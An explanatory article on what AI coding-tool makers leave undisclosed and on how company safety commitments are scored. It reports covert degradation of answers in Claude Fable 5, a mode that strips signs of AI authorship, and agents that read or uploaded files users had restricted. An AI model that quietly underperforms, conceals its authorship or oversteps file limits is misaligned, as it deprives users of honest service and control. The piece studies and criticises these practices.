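# What AI developers leave undisclosed in their products, and disclosure standards for developer tools

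## What coding tools do and what their makers say about them

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to read, write and run code for a user. Widely discussed examples in 2026 include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, xAI's Grok Build, Cursor, and ZCode from the Chinese company Z.ai. A programmer types a request such as "fix the failing tests", and the agent finds the relevant files, changes them and runs the tests again. It needs access to the programmer's files and command line, and it usually has to send some of what it finds to a company's servers because the model runs there.

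The makers of coding tools publish statements about them, such as safety pledges, privacy policies and help pages. During 2026, independent developers and researchers compared some of those statements with the products and several times found practices that the makers had not told users about. To judge these findings, readers need to know roughly what a coding agent normally does, because most data that leaves a user's machine does so for an obvious reason.

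### The path of one request

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, define an agent as a model plus a "harness", meaning everything around the model, including the main loop, tools and safety controls. They read the source code of eleven harnesses, the smallest about 100 lines long. When a user runs such a tool locally, the harness is roughly what "client" means here, the part on the user's machine. Outsiders can inspect the client, but not the server side, where the model runs.

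OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) that the Codex client first assembles a package of text. It contains standing instructions for the model, a list of tools the model may ask for, a description of the agent's permissions, any instructions from the user or project, the current folder, and finally the user's message. Here, "system prompt" means everything in the package except the user's message. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), a study built around a small research agent called Ark, notes that the agent sends the system prompt again with every request. Ark's system prompt is 33 lines, longer than its main loop. Claude Code also adds context as it works, such as a note when a file changes on disk, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

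At this point the user sees only the message they typed, but they can find the rest if they look. Codex's standing instructions are in a public code repository, and Claude Code has a command that shows what is taking up space in the model's context. If the client is closed-source, reading the exact wording requires extracting it from the program or its network traffic.

The client then sends the package to the company's server over an encrypted connection, which users can't see into without special software to intercept it. OpenAI's server arranges the parts into the final prompt and includes a system message whose content the server controls. Inspecting the client would not reveal that message.

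Next the model produces either a final answer or a request for the client to do something, such as run a command. Codex users get a summary of the model's reasoning, and the client also receives an encrypted version of the reasoning that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. The user can see the answer and the command, but has to rely on the company to learn which model produced them, whether a safeguard intervened, and what the company stored.

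If the model's response includes a command, the client runs it, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. File contents ordinarily leave the machine this way. In Bolin's example, the command reads a README file, and the next request includes the file's text. A single turn can involve hundreds of these exchanges.

The changes to the user's files are the most visible part of a coding tool's work, though the user may see them only afterwards. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. Recent versions start in Auto mode instead, where a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without asking. Claude Code keeps a plain-text record of each message, tool use and result on the user's disk, so a user with enough patience can reconstruct the session.

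Some traffic is outside this loop. Anthropic's *Data usage* help page lists usage metrics sent to Anthropic and error reports sent to Sentry, an outside error-logging service. Both are on by default for people who connect directly to Anthropic. The company states that the metrics contain no code or file paths. A user who follows the conversation on screen sees none of this traffic. The Hacker News' *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage* (2026) reported that Grok Build's uploads used a channel separate from the model's, so a user would not have seen those on screen either.

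### Why this access raises the stakes

A browser lets a web page receive what the visitor types or uploads, plus some technical details about the visitor's device, but it doesn't let the page open folders the visitor hasn't chosen. By contrast, Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, can run any command the user could run.

林 and 郑, in *智谱ZCode偷传代码风波追踪*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, list four powers that coding agents combine: reading every file in a project, running commands on their own, staying connected to the maker's servers, and receiving new settings in the background. 林 and 郑 argue that hardly any earlier consumer software had all four. Antivirus programs come fairly close, but they don't run commands that a remote model has just composed. The background settings (remote flags) matter particularly for disclosure because they can make a description that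 was accurate at installation wrong without the user updating anything.

Visitors to a web page mostly risk their own information, but a programmer's project folder may hold an employer's code, a client's records and the passwords to both. The Chinese technology site Huxiu points out in *智谱ZCode传包风波，那些没回答的事* (2026) that the developer clicks "agree", while employers and clients bear the harm of a leak. Better wording on the consent screen would not fix that, because employers and clients never see it.

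Akhond, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *Impossible to hide secret*, collected 446 Reddit posts about security and privacy problems with AI coding tools. Of the 194 posts about privacy, 45.9% were about a lack of transparency, meaning that the writer could not tell what a tool collected, kept or sent. This figure reflects doubt among people who chose to post, and is little evidence of how often the tools actually mishandle data.

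### Where companies make statements

A company's commitments are spread across at least seven places, each read by different people. Research exists on who reads privacy policies, but for the other texts, the readers named here are inferred from where each text appears and how long it is.

- A safety framework sets out how a company will handle dangerous capabilities in its models. Policymakers, researchers and other AI companies read it. Few people choosing a coding tool will.
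- A system card is the long technical and safety document that comes out with a model or product. Safety researchers read it, as do some journalists.
- A launch post announces the product. Customers and the press read it, so its claims travel furthest.
- A privacy policy gives the legal terms on personal data. Lawyers, regulators and corporate buyers read it.
- A help page explains how a feature works, mostly to users who already have a question about it.
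- A changelog lists what changed in each version. Its readers are developers chasing a bug, and outsiders looking for clues.
- A setting label is the handful of words beside a switch. Anyone who opens the settings reads it, at the very moment of deciding.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that consumers rarely read privacy policies and would need hundreds of hours to do so. Its own analysis of six US chatbot developers found that each spread its terms across multiple documents, at least six in OpenAI's case. Programmers may not use help pages much either. Akhond and colleagues found that 65 of 1,318 Reddit comments offering practical advice pointed to official documentation.

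Yet help pages can contain important facts. Consumers can learn from Anthropic's page that allowing their data to be used for model improvement also extends retention from 30 days to five years. By contrast, everyone reads setting labels, but the labels have room for very little. After the outcry over Grok Build, xAI added a privacy option, which the researcher who had exposed the uploads then tested. *What xAI Grok Build CLI actually sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) reports that the option controlled what xAI retained but did not block what the tool sent.

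Many companies publish little about the safety of their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for public information on 30 widely used agents, only some of them for coding. It found nothing for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and only four agents had their own system card. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories. But the index records what companies have published and involved no testing of how the agents behave. In March 2026, about three months after the index's cutoff date, Anthropic began the hidden-marker experiment in Claude Code that outsiders discovered that summer. A full set of safety documents is much weaker evidence of openness about topics the documents don't cover than about those they do.

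### Three ways a practice can be undisclosed

The clearest case of nondisclosure is a practice that none of the company's documents mention. Claude Code's marker seems to be an example, since Thereallo (2026), an independent developer, found it by reverse-engineering the client. Absence is hard to prove, however, because the terms are spread over half a dozen pages that the company can edit at any time. Anyone who claims that a practice was never disclosed should list the documents they checked and when they checked them.

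A practice can also be disclosed only where few people look. Z.ai's changelog for ZCode mentioned "repository snapshot upload" two days before a blogger exposed the practice, as 林 and 郑 report. Z.ai then disabled ZCode features, which Abdullahi (2026) covered in *Z.ai Disables ZCode Features Over Privacy Concerns*. How obscure a place has to be before it counts is a matter of judgement. Claude Code has a setting for turning off "nonessential traffic", but it does not stop one safety check, which sends Anthropic the name of each website the agent is about to fetch. Anthropic explains this clearly on its *Data usage* page and provides a separate switch, but a user who relied on the name of the first setting would still be surprised. This looks like a mild case, given how little the check sends.

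Finally, a tool's documentation or settings can contradict what it does. Akhond and colleagues followed up a Reddit complaint that GitHub Copilot ignored restrictions on a file of passwords and keys. They set up the same restrictions, and after two rounds of debugging Copilot read the file and tried to change it. This could well be a bug, but the result for the user is the same. Such a contradiction can do more damage than disclosing nothing, because the setting gives users a reason to leave their secrets where they are.

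### Five kinds of withheld practice

Where a company disclosed something is a separate matter from what it left out. The cases of 2026 fall into five kinds.

| What the company withholds | An example from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Collecting data | Grok Build uploaded whole code repositories, including a file that the tester had told the agent not to open, as The Hacker News reported |
| Identifying users | Claude Code altered a date line in its system prompt according to the user's time zone and server address, as Thereallo found |
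| Changing or substituting the model | Cursor launched its Composer 2 model without saying that it had built it on another company's model |
| Weakening answers on purpose | A safeguard in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 hands some requests to a weaker model |
| Hiding that AI wrote something | Leaked Claude Code source contained a mode that strips signs of AI authorship from contributions to public projects |

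Two of these cases need qualifying. Anthropic announced that Fable 5 had such safeguards, so how much was withheld, if anything, depends on what each document told users about them. The authorship case is narrower than it first appeared. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* presented the code as part of the tool in general, but *Claude Code's Undercover Mode*, by the blogger finisky, says the mode existed only in Anthropic's internal builds. If so, customers never had the mode, and the people who weren't told were those who received code from Anthropic's staff. The public version can credit Claude as co-author of a change, and Anthropic has since signed a European code of practice on marking AI-generated content, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

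### Trade secrets and facts a user needs

Companies have good reasons to protect trade secrets such as training methods, the names of unreleased models and the exact rules for catching abusive accounts, and users lose little by not knowing them. Users need the facts that could change their decisions about whether to install a tool, which folders to open with it, which settings to switch off, and whether a client's contract allows it. These facts include whether code leaves the user's machine, where it goes, how long the company keeps it, and whether the answer comes from the model the user chose.

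Alex Kim, a developer who analysed the leaked Claude Code source, made a similar distinction about the authorship code. Kim wrote that hiding internal codenames was reasonable, but "having the AI actively pretend to be human is a different thing."

Disclosure is difficult when it might defeat the purpose of the practice. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer described the marker as an experiment against unauthorised resellers and distillation (the training of a rival model on Claude's outputs). Publishing the exact pattern would have told resellers what to remove. But a company can usually disclose that a practice exists without revealing how it works. OpenAI keeps the content of Codex's reasoning encrypted, but tells users in Bolin's post that the encrypted block exists and what it is for. Anthropic could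 have stated that requests carry signals for detecting resale and kept the signals secret. Some resellers would then have looked for the signals, which is a real drawback, though the marker stayed secret for only a few months anyway.

The case for keeping a coding tool's client code secret is weaker than it may appear. OpenAI develops Codex's client in public, and xAI released the whole Grok Build codebase soon after the backlash over the tool's uploads (Willison, *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*).

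## Scoring companies on the commitments they publish

Many of AI companies' published commitments are so loosely worded that nobody could show a company had broken them. In 2023, for example, a group of companies promised the White House that they would work on "advancing privacy". Anyone who wants to check such a promise first has to decide what would count as keeping it. Researchers usually split the promise into indicators, which are narrow questions that evidence can answer, and add up the answers.

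### One pledge, worked through

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses 30 indicators to score the companies on those promises. One indicator concerns model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who gets a copy of the weights can run the model without the company's permission. The companies promised to protect their weights, including by "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it".

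That wording doesn't specify what sort of limit is enough, or how an outsider would know about it. Wang and colleagues kept the wording as their indicator and added a criterion. The company must restrict access to the weights to people who need them for their role. Limits on access to data or code don't count. They accepted as evidence only what the company itself had made public by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 if that material met the criterion and 0 if it didn't, or if they found nothing.

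| Company | What the company had published | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It built a service that manages staff access to sensitive resources, including model weights | 1 |
| Microsoft | It controls access to its AI technology and logs access requests | 1 |
| Anthropic | Its safety policy discusses access management tools, but not restrictions on the weights specifically | 0 |
| Cohere | It limits access to cloud infrastructure to authorised employees who need it | 0 |

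Microsoft's point looks generous. The reason Wang and colleagues recorded for it doesn't mention weights, and Anthropic and Cohere lost the point for the same omission. Microsoft's own document may be more specific, but the example shows that a yes-or-no question with a written criterion still leaves room for judgement. Outsiders can spot cases like this because Wang and colleagues published a reason for every score.

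The same steps work for a coding tool. A scorer could turn "We take your privacy seriously" into the question "Does the company state how long it keeps the code that the tool sends?" Acceptable evidence would be a dated company page that names the tool and gives a retention period. A page that covered only the company's chatbot would score 0, for the same reason that Cohere's cloud policy did.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

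Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. There were eight commitments:

- testing models for dangerous behaviour by attacking them (red-teaming)
- sharing information about risks
- protecting model weights
- rewarding outsiders who report flaws
- marking AI-generated audio and images
- reporting publicly on what models can and can't do
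- researching risks to society
- using AI on major problems such as climate change

Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies did these things.

Wang and colleagues drew between two and seven indicators from each commitment. They collected the main documents from each company, then used an AI search service to find more and read the results themselves. Two team members independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363 pairs (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

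The team calls that agreement substantial, but it was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. About half of the final scores were positive, so two people scoring at random would have agreed roughly half the time. Differences of a few points between companies therefore mean little. The team attributes much of the disagreement to vague pledges and to uneven detail in how companies document their work.

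The average score was 53.3%, according to the results section of the paper Wang and colleagues published in the proceedings of AIES, an academic conference on AI, ethics and society. That figure matches the individual scores, but the paper's abstract gives 54% and the abstract on the conference's web page gives 52%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which helps to sell them, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

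The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' normal business fitted the pledges better. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, seems to explain the gap better than the date of signing. Six of the seven early signatories were members, and they averaged 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average. Part of the members' lead comes from the scoring itself, because membership alone earned two of the 30 points.

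Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. According to the abstract, they averaged 17% on this commitment and 11 of the 16 scored zero, but the results section puts the average at 22.9%. The difference seems to be due to Palantir. The full version's grid of scores gives Palantir all three points for weight security, while the text lists it among the zeros, and three points out of 48 account exactly for the discrepancy. The 17% fits the rest of the text better, since Wang and colleagues write that no company received full marks. Companies can reasonably withhold some details, as a detailed account of their security could help an attacker. Still, each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably publish more.

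The highest average, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but it is misleading because eight of the companies had no flagship model that produced audio or images and automatically received all four points. These automatic points make up an eighth of all the points awarded in the study. Leaving them out would lower Anthropic's score from 80% to 77% and Cohere's from 43% to 35%. A better method would mark such indicators "not applicable" and drop them from the total.

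Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to governments that negotiate commitments like these:

1. A commitment should state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.
2. It should fit the company's role. Asking for stronger protection of model weights makes little sense for a company that mostly doesn't build models.
3. It should let the public check. Companies could, for instance, publish a report six months after signing that lists what they did about each commitment.

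Anthropic has a web page that lists its voluntary commitments alongside the steps it has taken. Wang and colleagues commend the page but do not say that the steps are sufficient. They are more critical of how some other companies report their progress. Salesforce, for example, counted its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, towards its commitments but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems.

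### Sending a report to see who answers

In February 2024, a reviewer tested one of these promises more directly. The reviewer looked up how companies that had made commitments to the US and UK governments received reports of ordinary security flaws and of problems with the models themselves, then sent the companies test reports to see whether the process worked.

Google and Nvidia scored 20 out of 20, Anthropic 13, OpenAI 12 and Stability AI 1. Listing a contact address and responding to queries would have earned a company 17 points, enough for a place in the top five. The companies knew how to do this, since the reviewer found a press contact for each of them within minutes.

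The results differ sharply from those of Wang and colleagues, who gave OpenAI both available points for outside reporting of flaws and Nvidia none. The two exercises had cut-off dates about ten months apart and measured different things. Wang and colleagues looked for a published bounty, which is close to the commitment in the White House text, while the 2024 reviewer checked whether a report would reach someone who would deal with it. A company can do that well without paying anybody. The 2024 test is more useful to a developer who has just found a flaw in a coding tool.

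A single test of a company's conduct shows only how it behaved on one occasion, and many pledges are impossible for outsiders to test. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can test the security of its model weights. But outsiders can try reporting channels, opt-out settings and deletion requests, so anyone scoring those commitments should test them as well as read the policy.

### Three wider indexes

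The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement instead of yes-or-no questions. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside reviewers used this evidence to grade each company in the domains within their expertise, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the domains, and published the results in July.

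| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- |

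The overall grade is of very little use for judging a coding tool, because it also covers plans for controlling superhuman AI, protection for whistleblowers and military contracts. Two of the 37 indicators are close to what someone installing a coding agent would care about: whether the company publishes its system prompts, and how well it protects users' data. The reviewers graded whole domains, so neither indicator has its own grade.

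Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI, and that the Future of Life Institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risks. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises companies that release their model weights openly, because their customers add their own safety controls. These are fair reasons to treat the grades as the opinion of one informed group. The institute also says that it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

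*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures only what companies disclose. It scores 13 developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products build on) on 100 indicators covering how the companies build, release and distribute the models. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

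Changes in the method may explain some of that fall. The team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and scored several companies for the first time. For six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, it also had to gather the information itself. But some companies did stop disclosing information they used to publish. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

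None of the 100 indicators is specifically about coding agents, but several matter to their users. Wan and colleagues check whether a company discloses its system prompt, a log of changes to the model, and how it tells users that their data goes into training. They also ask about quantization, which compresses a model to make it cheaper to run but can lower its quality. OpenAI earned the point for its policy on keeping and deleting data and Anthropic did not, even though Anthropic's help page now gives retention periods. The page may have changed since the scoring, or the criterion may have required more than retention periods.

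The AI Agent Index, in which Staufer and colleagues recorded public information on 30 agents, covers developer tools most directly. It includes Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, but leaves out products that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot. The coding agents disclosed more than most. Claude Code and Codex each had their own system card, and Codex was one of only three products for which the team found documented third-party testing. Codex and Gemini CLI also have open-source harnesses, so outsiders can check some of their makers' claims.

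This kind of record goes out of date quickly. Staufer and colleagues noted in their index that command-line agents asked users to confirm sensitive steps such as file edits and commands. Claude Code now starts in Auto mode instead, so someone who relied on the index a year later could be wrong about a basic control in the tool.

### When the company rewrites the promise

Companies also change their commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a commitment to pause unilaterally if its models approached certain danger thresholds. Under the new version, according to a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic will only consider a pause, and what it does depends partly on its competitors. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned similar pledges.

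The new condition points to the main reason for the change. If one company stops while its rivals carry on, the world may be no safer, and less careful developers may take the lead. Withdrawing a promise openly also has some merit if the company no longer intends to keep it. But a promise to pause was supposed to withstand exactly this kind of competitive pressure. If each company's restraint depends on everyone else's, they can all race ahead without breaking their promises. One of the institute's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

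To score a case like this, it helps to treat three questions separately.

The first is whether the company broke the old promise while it was in force, which is different from withdrawing it. To show a breach, a scorer would need evidence that, before changing the text, Anthropic reached the point at which it had promised to pause and carried on. This requires a dated copy of each version. Companies often take old documents down, so it helps to archive them, as Staufer and colleagues did with every web page they used.

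The second is what the company promises now, and the result depends on the choice of indicator. Anthropic scores 1 both before and after February on "Does the company have a published policy on pausing?", but its score falls from 1 to 0 on "Does the company commit to pausing whatever its competitors do?" A score based only on whether a document exists doesn't change when the document is weakened. It is also becoming less informative now that some laws require large developers to publish a safety framework.

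Finally, a separate entry should record whether each commitment was strengthened, unchanged, weakened or withdrawn, with the date and the company's stated reason. Otherwise, a company can improve its record by promising less. Anthropic still received the best grade of the nine companies for its safety framework, a B-, because the reviewers found it the most detailed. The grade may be reasonable for the document, but a reader who saw only the grade wouldn't learn that Anthropic had just removed its best-known promise.

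The withdrawal continued to damage trust in Anthropic. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the February decision, and that the statement also accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's first place in the July index, which it earned with a C+, because a company can be ahead of its competitors and still fall short of what the signatories would call safe.

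### What a good score can hide

All of these scorecards except the 2024 test depend largely on what companies publish, so a company can score well while its product does something it hasn't disclosed. The Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic's "industry-leading transparency", citing its published system prompts among other things. When the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, Claude Code's hidden marker had been in use for about three months. Outsiders hadn't yet found the marker, and the reviewers couldn't have discovered it by reading published documents more carefully.

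Poor scores don't reliably identify the companies with undisclosed practices either. xAI, whose Grok Build uploaded whole repositories, got an F. Z.ai, whose ZCode did something similar, ranked fifth of nine, and the institute called it more transparent than its Chinese peers. Cursor's maker launched a model without naming the one it was built on, but the company isn't among the nine graded. These cases are too few to establish how well the grades predict undisclosed practices in general, but they show that someone choosing a coding tool shouldn't rely on the grades to predict them.

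Sometimes the scoring rules exclude contrary evidence. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for a constructive step even if it was doing the opposite elsewhere. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the team notes that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Amazon earned its privacy point by publishing research on privacy. Under the same rule, a company could earn that point even if its coding tool uploaded files that the user had told it not to read.

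Silence causes the opposite error. Wang and colleagues gave a zero both when a company's documents fell short and when they found none, and Nvidia's zeros for outside reporting show how far such a score can be from a company's conduct. They defend the rule on the ground that the companies made these promises in public and say they favour transparency. The rule also gives companies a reason to publish more, and it works tolerably for that purpose, but it is a poor description of what they do.

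Staufer and colleagues handle this better. They write "none found" if they found no public information, "none" if they confirmed that a feature was absent, and "not applicable" if the question didn't fit the product. They also gave companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded at all, and four of the 30 offered substantive comments, so most of the gaps remained.

These labels still describe only what companies have published. For a coding tool, each commitment needs a second entry for what outsiders have observed, left blank until someone has checked. For Grok Build's privacy option, the first entry would record that xAI offers the setting, and the second would record cereblab's finding that it didn't stop the tool from sending data.

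## Comparing a launch announcement with the technical document behind it

A launch post can leave out a practice that the system card for the same release describes in full. Scorecards tend to miss the omission because they give credit for a disclosure wherever it appears. A reader can find it by comparing the two documents, without programming or using the product.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is a good case to practise on. In the launch post, Anthropic told customers about three kinds of request that Fable 5 would hand to a weaker model, with a notice each time. In Section 1.5 of the 319-page system card, Anthropic described a fourth kind, which Fable 5 would answer in a deliberately weakened way with no notice.

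### The procedure

1. Collect every document the company issued for the release. For Fable 5, these include the launch post, the system card and a page for developers, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Statements to journalists and on social media count too.
2. Save a dated copy of each document on the day of release, and another whenever it changes.
3. Choose one subject, such as "When does the user get less than the model they chose?", and copy out every sentence about it, with page numbers.
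4. Put the sentences in a table, with a row for each question and a column for each document. If a document doesn't answer a question, record that too.

Dated copies of the Fable 5 documents became useful within two days, when Anthropic rewrote the disputed paragraph but left the date on the cover of its *System Card* (2026) as 9 June. Anthropic added a changelog that lists the rewritten sections, which is good practice, but it doesn't reproduce the old wording. Readers can still check that wording because Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quote it at length.

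Finding the right sentences to copy out depends on the search terms. In the launch post, Anthropic called its new safeguards "classifiers", meaning separate AI systems that detect certain requests. The passage Interconnects quoted about the fourth safeguard uses "safeguards" and "interventions" instead, so a search for "classifier" would have missed it. Searching for words related to what a user would want to know, such as "visible", "notify" and "limit", works better. The card's executive summary wouldn't have helped, since it mentions only biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted areas.

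### What the Fable 5 documents contained

The fourth safeguard covered "frontier LLM development", or building the most capable language models. Anthropic's examples were systems for a model's initial training, infrastructure for spreading training over many machines, and AI chip design. The launch post in the table is Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

| Question | Launch post, 9 June | System card, 9 June | System card, revised 11 June |
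|---|---|---|---|
| Which requests do the new safeguards cover? | Cybersecurity; biology and chemistry; distillation | Those three areas and frontier LLM development | All four areas |
| What happens to a frontier LLM development request? | Not mentioned | Fable 5 answers less effectively | Claude Opus 4.8 answers, or the API refuses |
| Does the user find out? | Yes, for the three areas | Yes for the three areas, no for frontier LLM development | Yes, for all four |
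| How often does this happen? | In under 5% of sessions, for the three areas | In about 0.03% of traffic, for frontier LLM development | No figure in Section 1.5 |

The API is the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model.

Nothing in the launch post was clearly false. Anthropic promised a notice whenever a request in the three areas went to Opus 4.8, and the system card was consistent with that. The post also referred readers to the card for the "wider suite of safeguards". But Anthropic introduced its list with "The following are the areas covered by the classifiers", so a customer could reasonably have thought the list was complete and assumed Fable 5 never weakened an answer without notice. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) listed the same three areas on launch day and did not mention the fourth.

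A copy of the post from 13 June still leaves out frontier LLM development, although Anthropic had by then edited the post to credit a biotechnology company and add a notice about access to the model. Anthropic had corrected the system card but not the post, which was the page customers were most likely to read.

The two frequencies in the table aren't comparable, because one is a share of sessions and the other a share of "traffic", which the quoted passage doesn't define. Anthropic also estimated that the weakened answers would be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected around 30% of their traffic (0.03 divided by 0.1). Companies that train models probably send much more than average, so the real share was probably lower. Still, the safeguard could have affected a substantial share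 of those organisations' traffic, even though the percentage across all users sounds negligible.

The same procedure works for data retention. In the launch post, Anthropic said it would now keep data from business customers and promised to delete it after 30 days "in almost all cases". The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the company can keep prompts and outputs for up to two years if it flags a policy violation. The word "almost" is a reason to look for the exception in another document. Microsoft restricted internal use of Fable 5 because of the data retention.

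### What the hidden safeguard did

Press accounts disagree about how the original safeguard worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Fable 5 would default to a less capable model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* also described quiet rerouting to a lesser model and said the documentation hadn't disclosed it.

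The original Section 1.5 contradicts both accounts. In the passage that Willison quoted, Anthropic wrote that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." It would instead limit the model's effectiveness through methods "such as" these:

- prompt modification, which changes the text the model receives
- steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it works
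- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's behaviour by training a small number of its weights or a small add-on

The words "such as" leave open which of these methods Anthropic used. The revised card supports the same account. In a section on the model's welfare, Anthropic describes the first version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

The hidden safeguard applied to people who asked Claude to help them build a model. It is easy to confuse with the safeguard against distillation because both restrict Anthropic's competitors. The distillation safeguard applied to attempts to collect Claude's outputs as training material for another model, and it used a visible fallback from the start.

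Fable 5 itself produced the weakened answers, so a label reading "Fable 5" would have been accurate. A tester who checked only which model had answered would not have found the problem.

### Two days of objections

Readers found the paragraph within hours of the release. They objected to Anthropic's own description of the safeguard and didn't need to observe it operating. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected responses from researchers, developers and policy experts, including some who usually side with Anthropic.

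Much of the anger was about the secrecy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user is "categorically misaligned AI". He accepted that Anthropic had the right to restrict cybersecurity and biology openly, but asked why it hadn't treated AI research the same way.

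Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who leads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these abilities slows scientific progress. Mowshowitz (2026), however, argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help others develop frontier models, even if some were competitive, but called the concealment a serious mistake.

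In the card, Anthropic explained that it might speed up developers who build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected the least scrupulous developers to ignore them. After the backlash, a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Anthropic also wanted to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to erode the American lead in chips. That reason doesn't appear in Section 1.5, though chip design is among the examples there. A comparison table should have a row for stated reasons, because they can differ between audiences.

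On 10 June Anthropic told reporters that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". The next day the company's account for developers published a longer explanation, which the Hacker News user frb shared in full in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*.

Under the new arrangement, flagged requests in Anthropic's apps go to Opus 4.8 and the user sees a notice. On the API, the server refuses the request by default and returns a reason with a category. Developers can choose to have another model answer instead, and the response then records the switch. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) was disappointed that the restriction remained and wanted Anthropic to drop the category entirely.

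### The argument over invisible safeguards

Anthropic described the safeguard in the card but hid each occasion on which the safeguard acted. It argued that a visible safeguard gives feedback to people trying to get round it, because they can see whether each attempt has worked. To withstand that probing, a visible safeguard has to cover a wider range of requests, including some harmless ones, and making it robust takes time. An invisible safeguard gives them much less feedback, so Anthropic could aim it narrowly and release the model sooner. In the statement that frb shared, the company claimed "very few false positives" for this approach.

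This argument is serious because, if the claim was right, the hidden version interfered with fewer innocent people than the visible one that replaced it. But Anthropic had accepted the drawbacks of visibility for cybersecurity and biology, where it feared much more direct harm. That suggests it could have done the same here, even if that meant a later launch or a broader restriction.

The main objection is that people can't report a mistake they don't know about. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it asked users to report wrongly flagged requests through a command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down button or an appeal form. None of these would have helped someone much if they received a weakened answer and thought it was the best the model could produce. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov adds that such a customer would have paid full price for the answer and probably blamed their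 own prompt or data.

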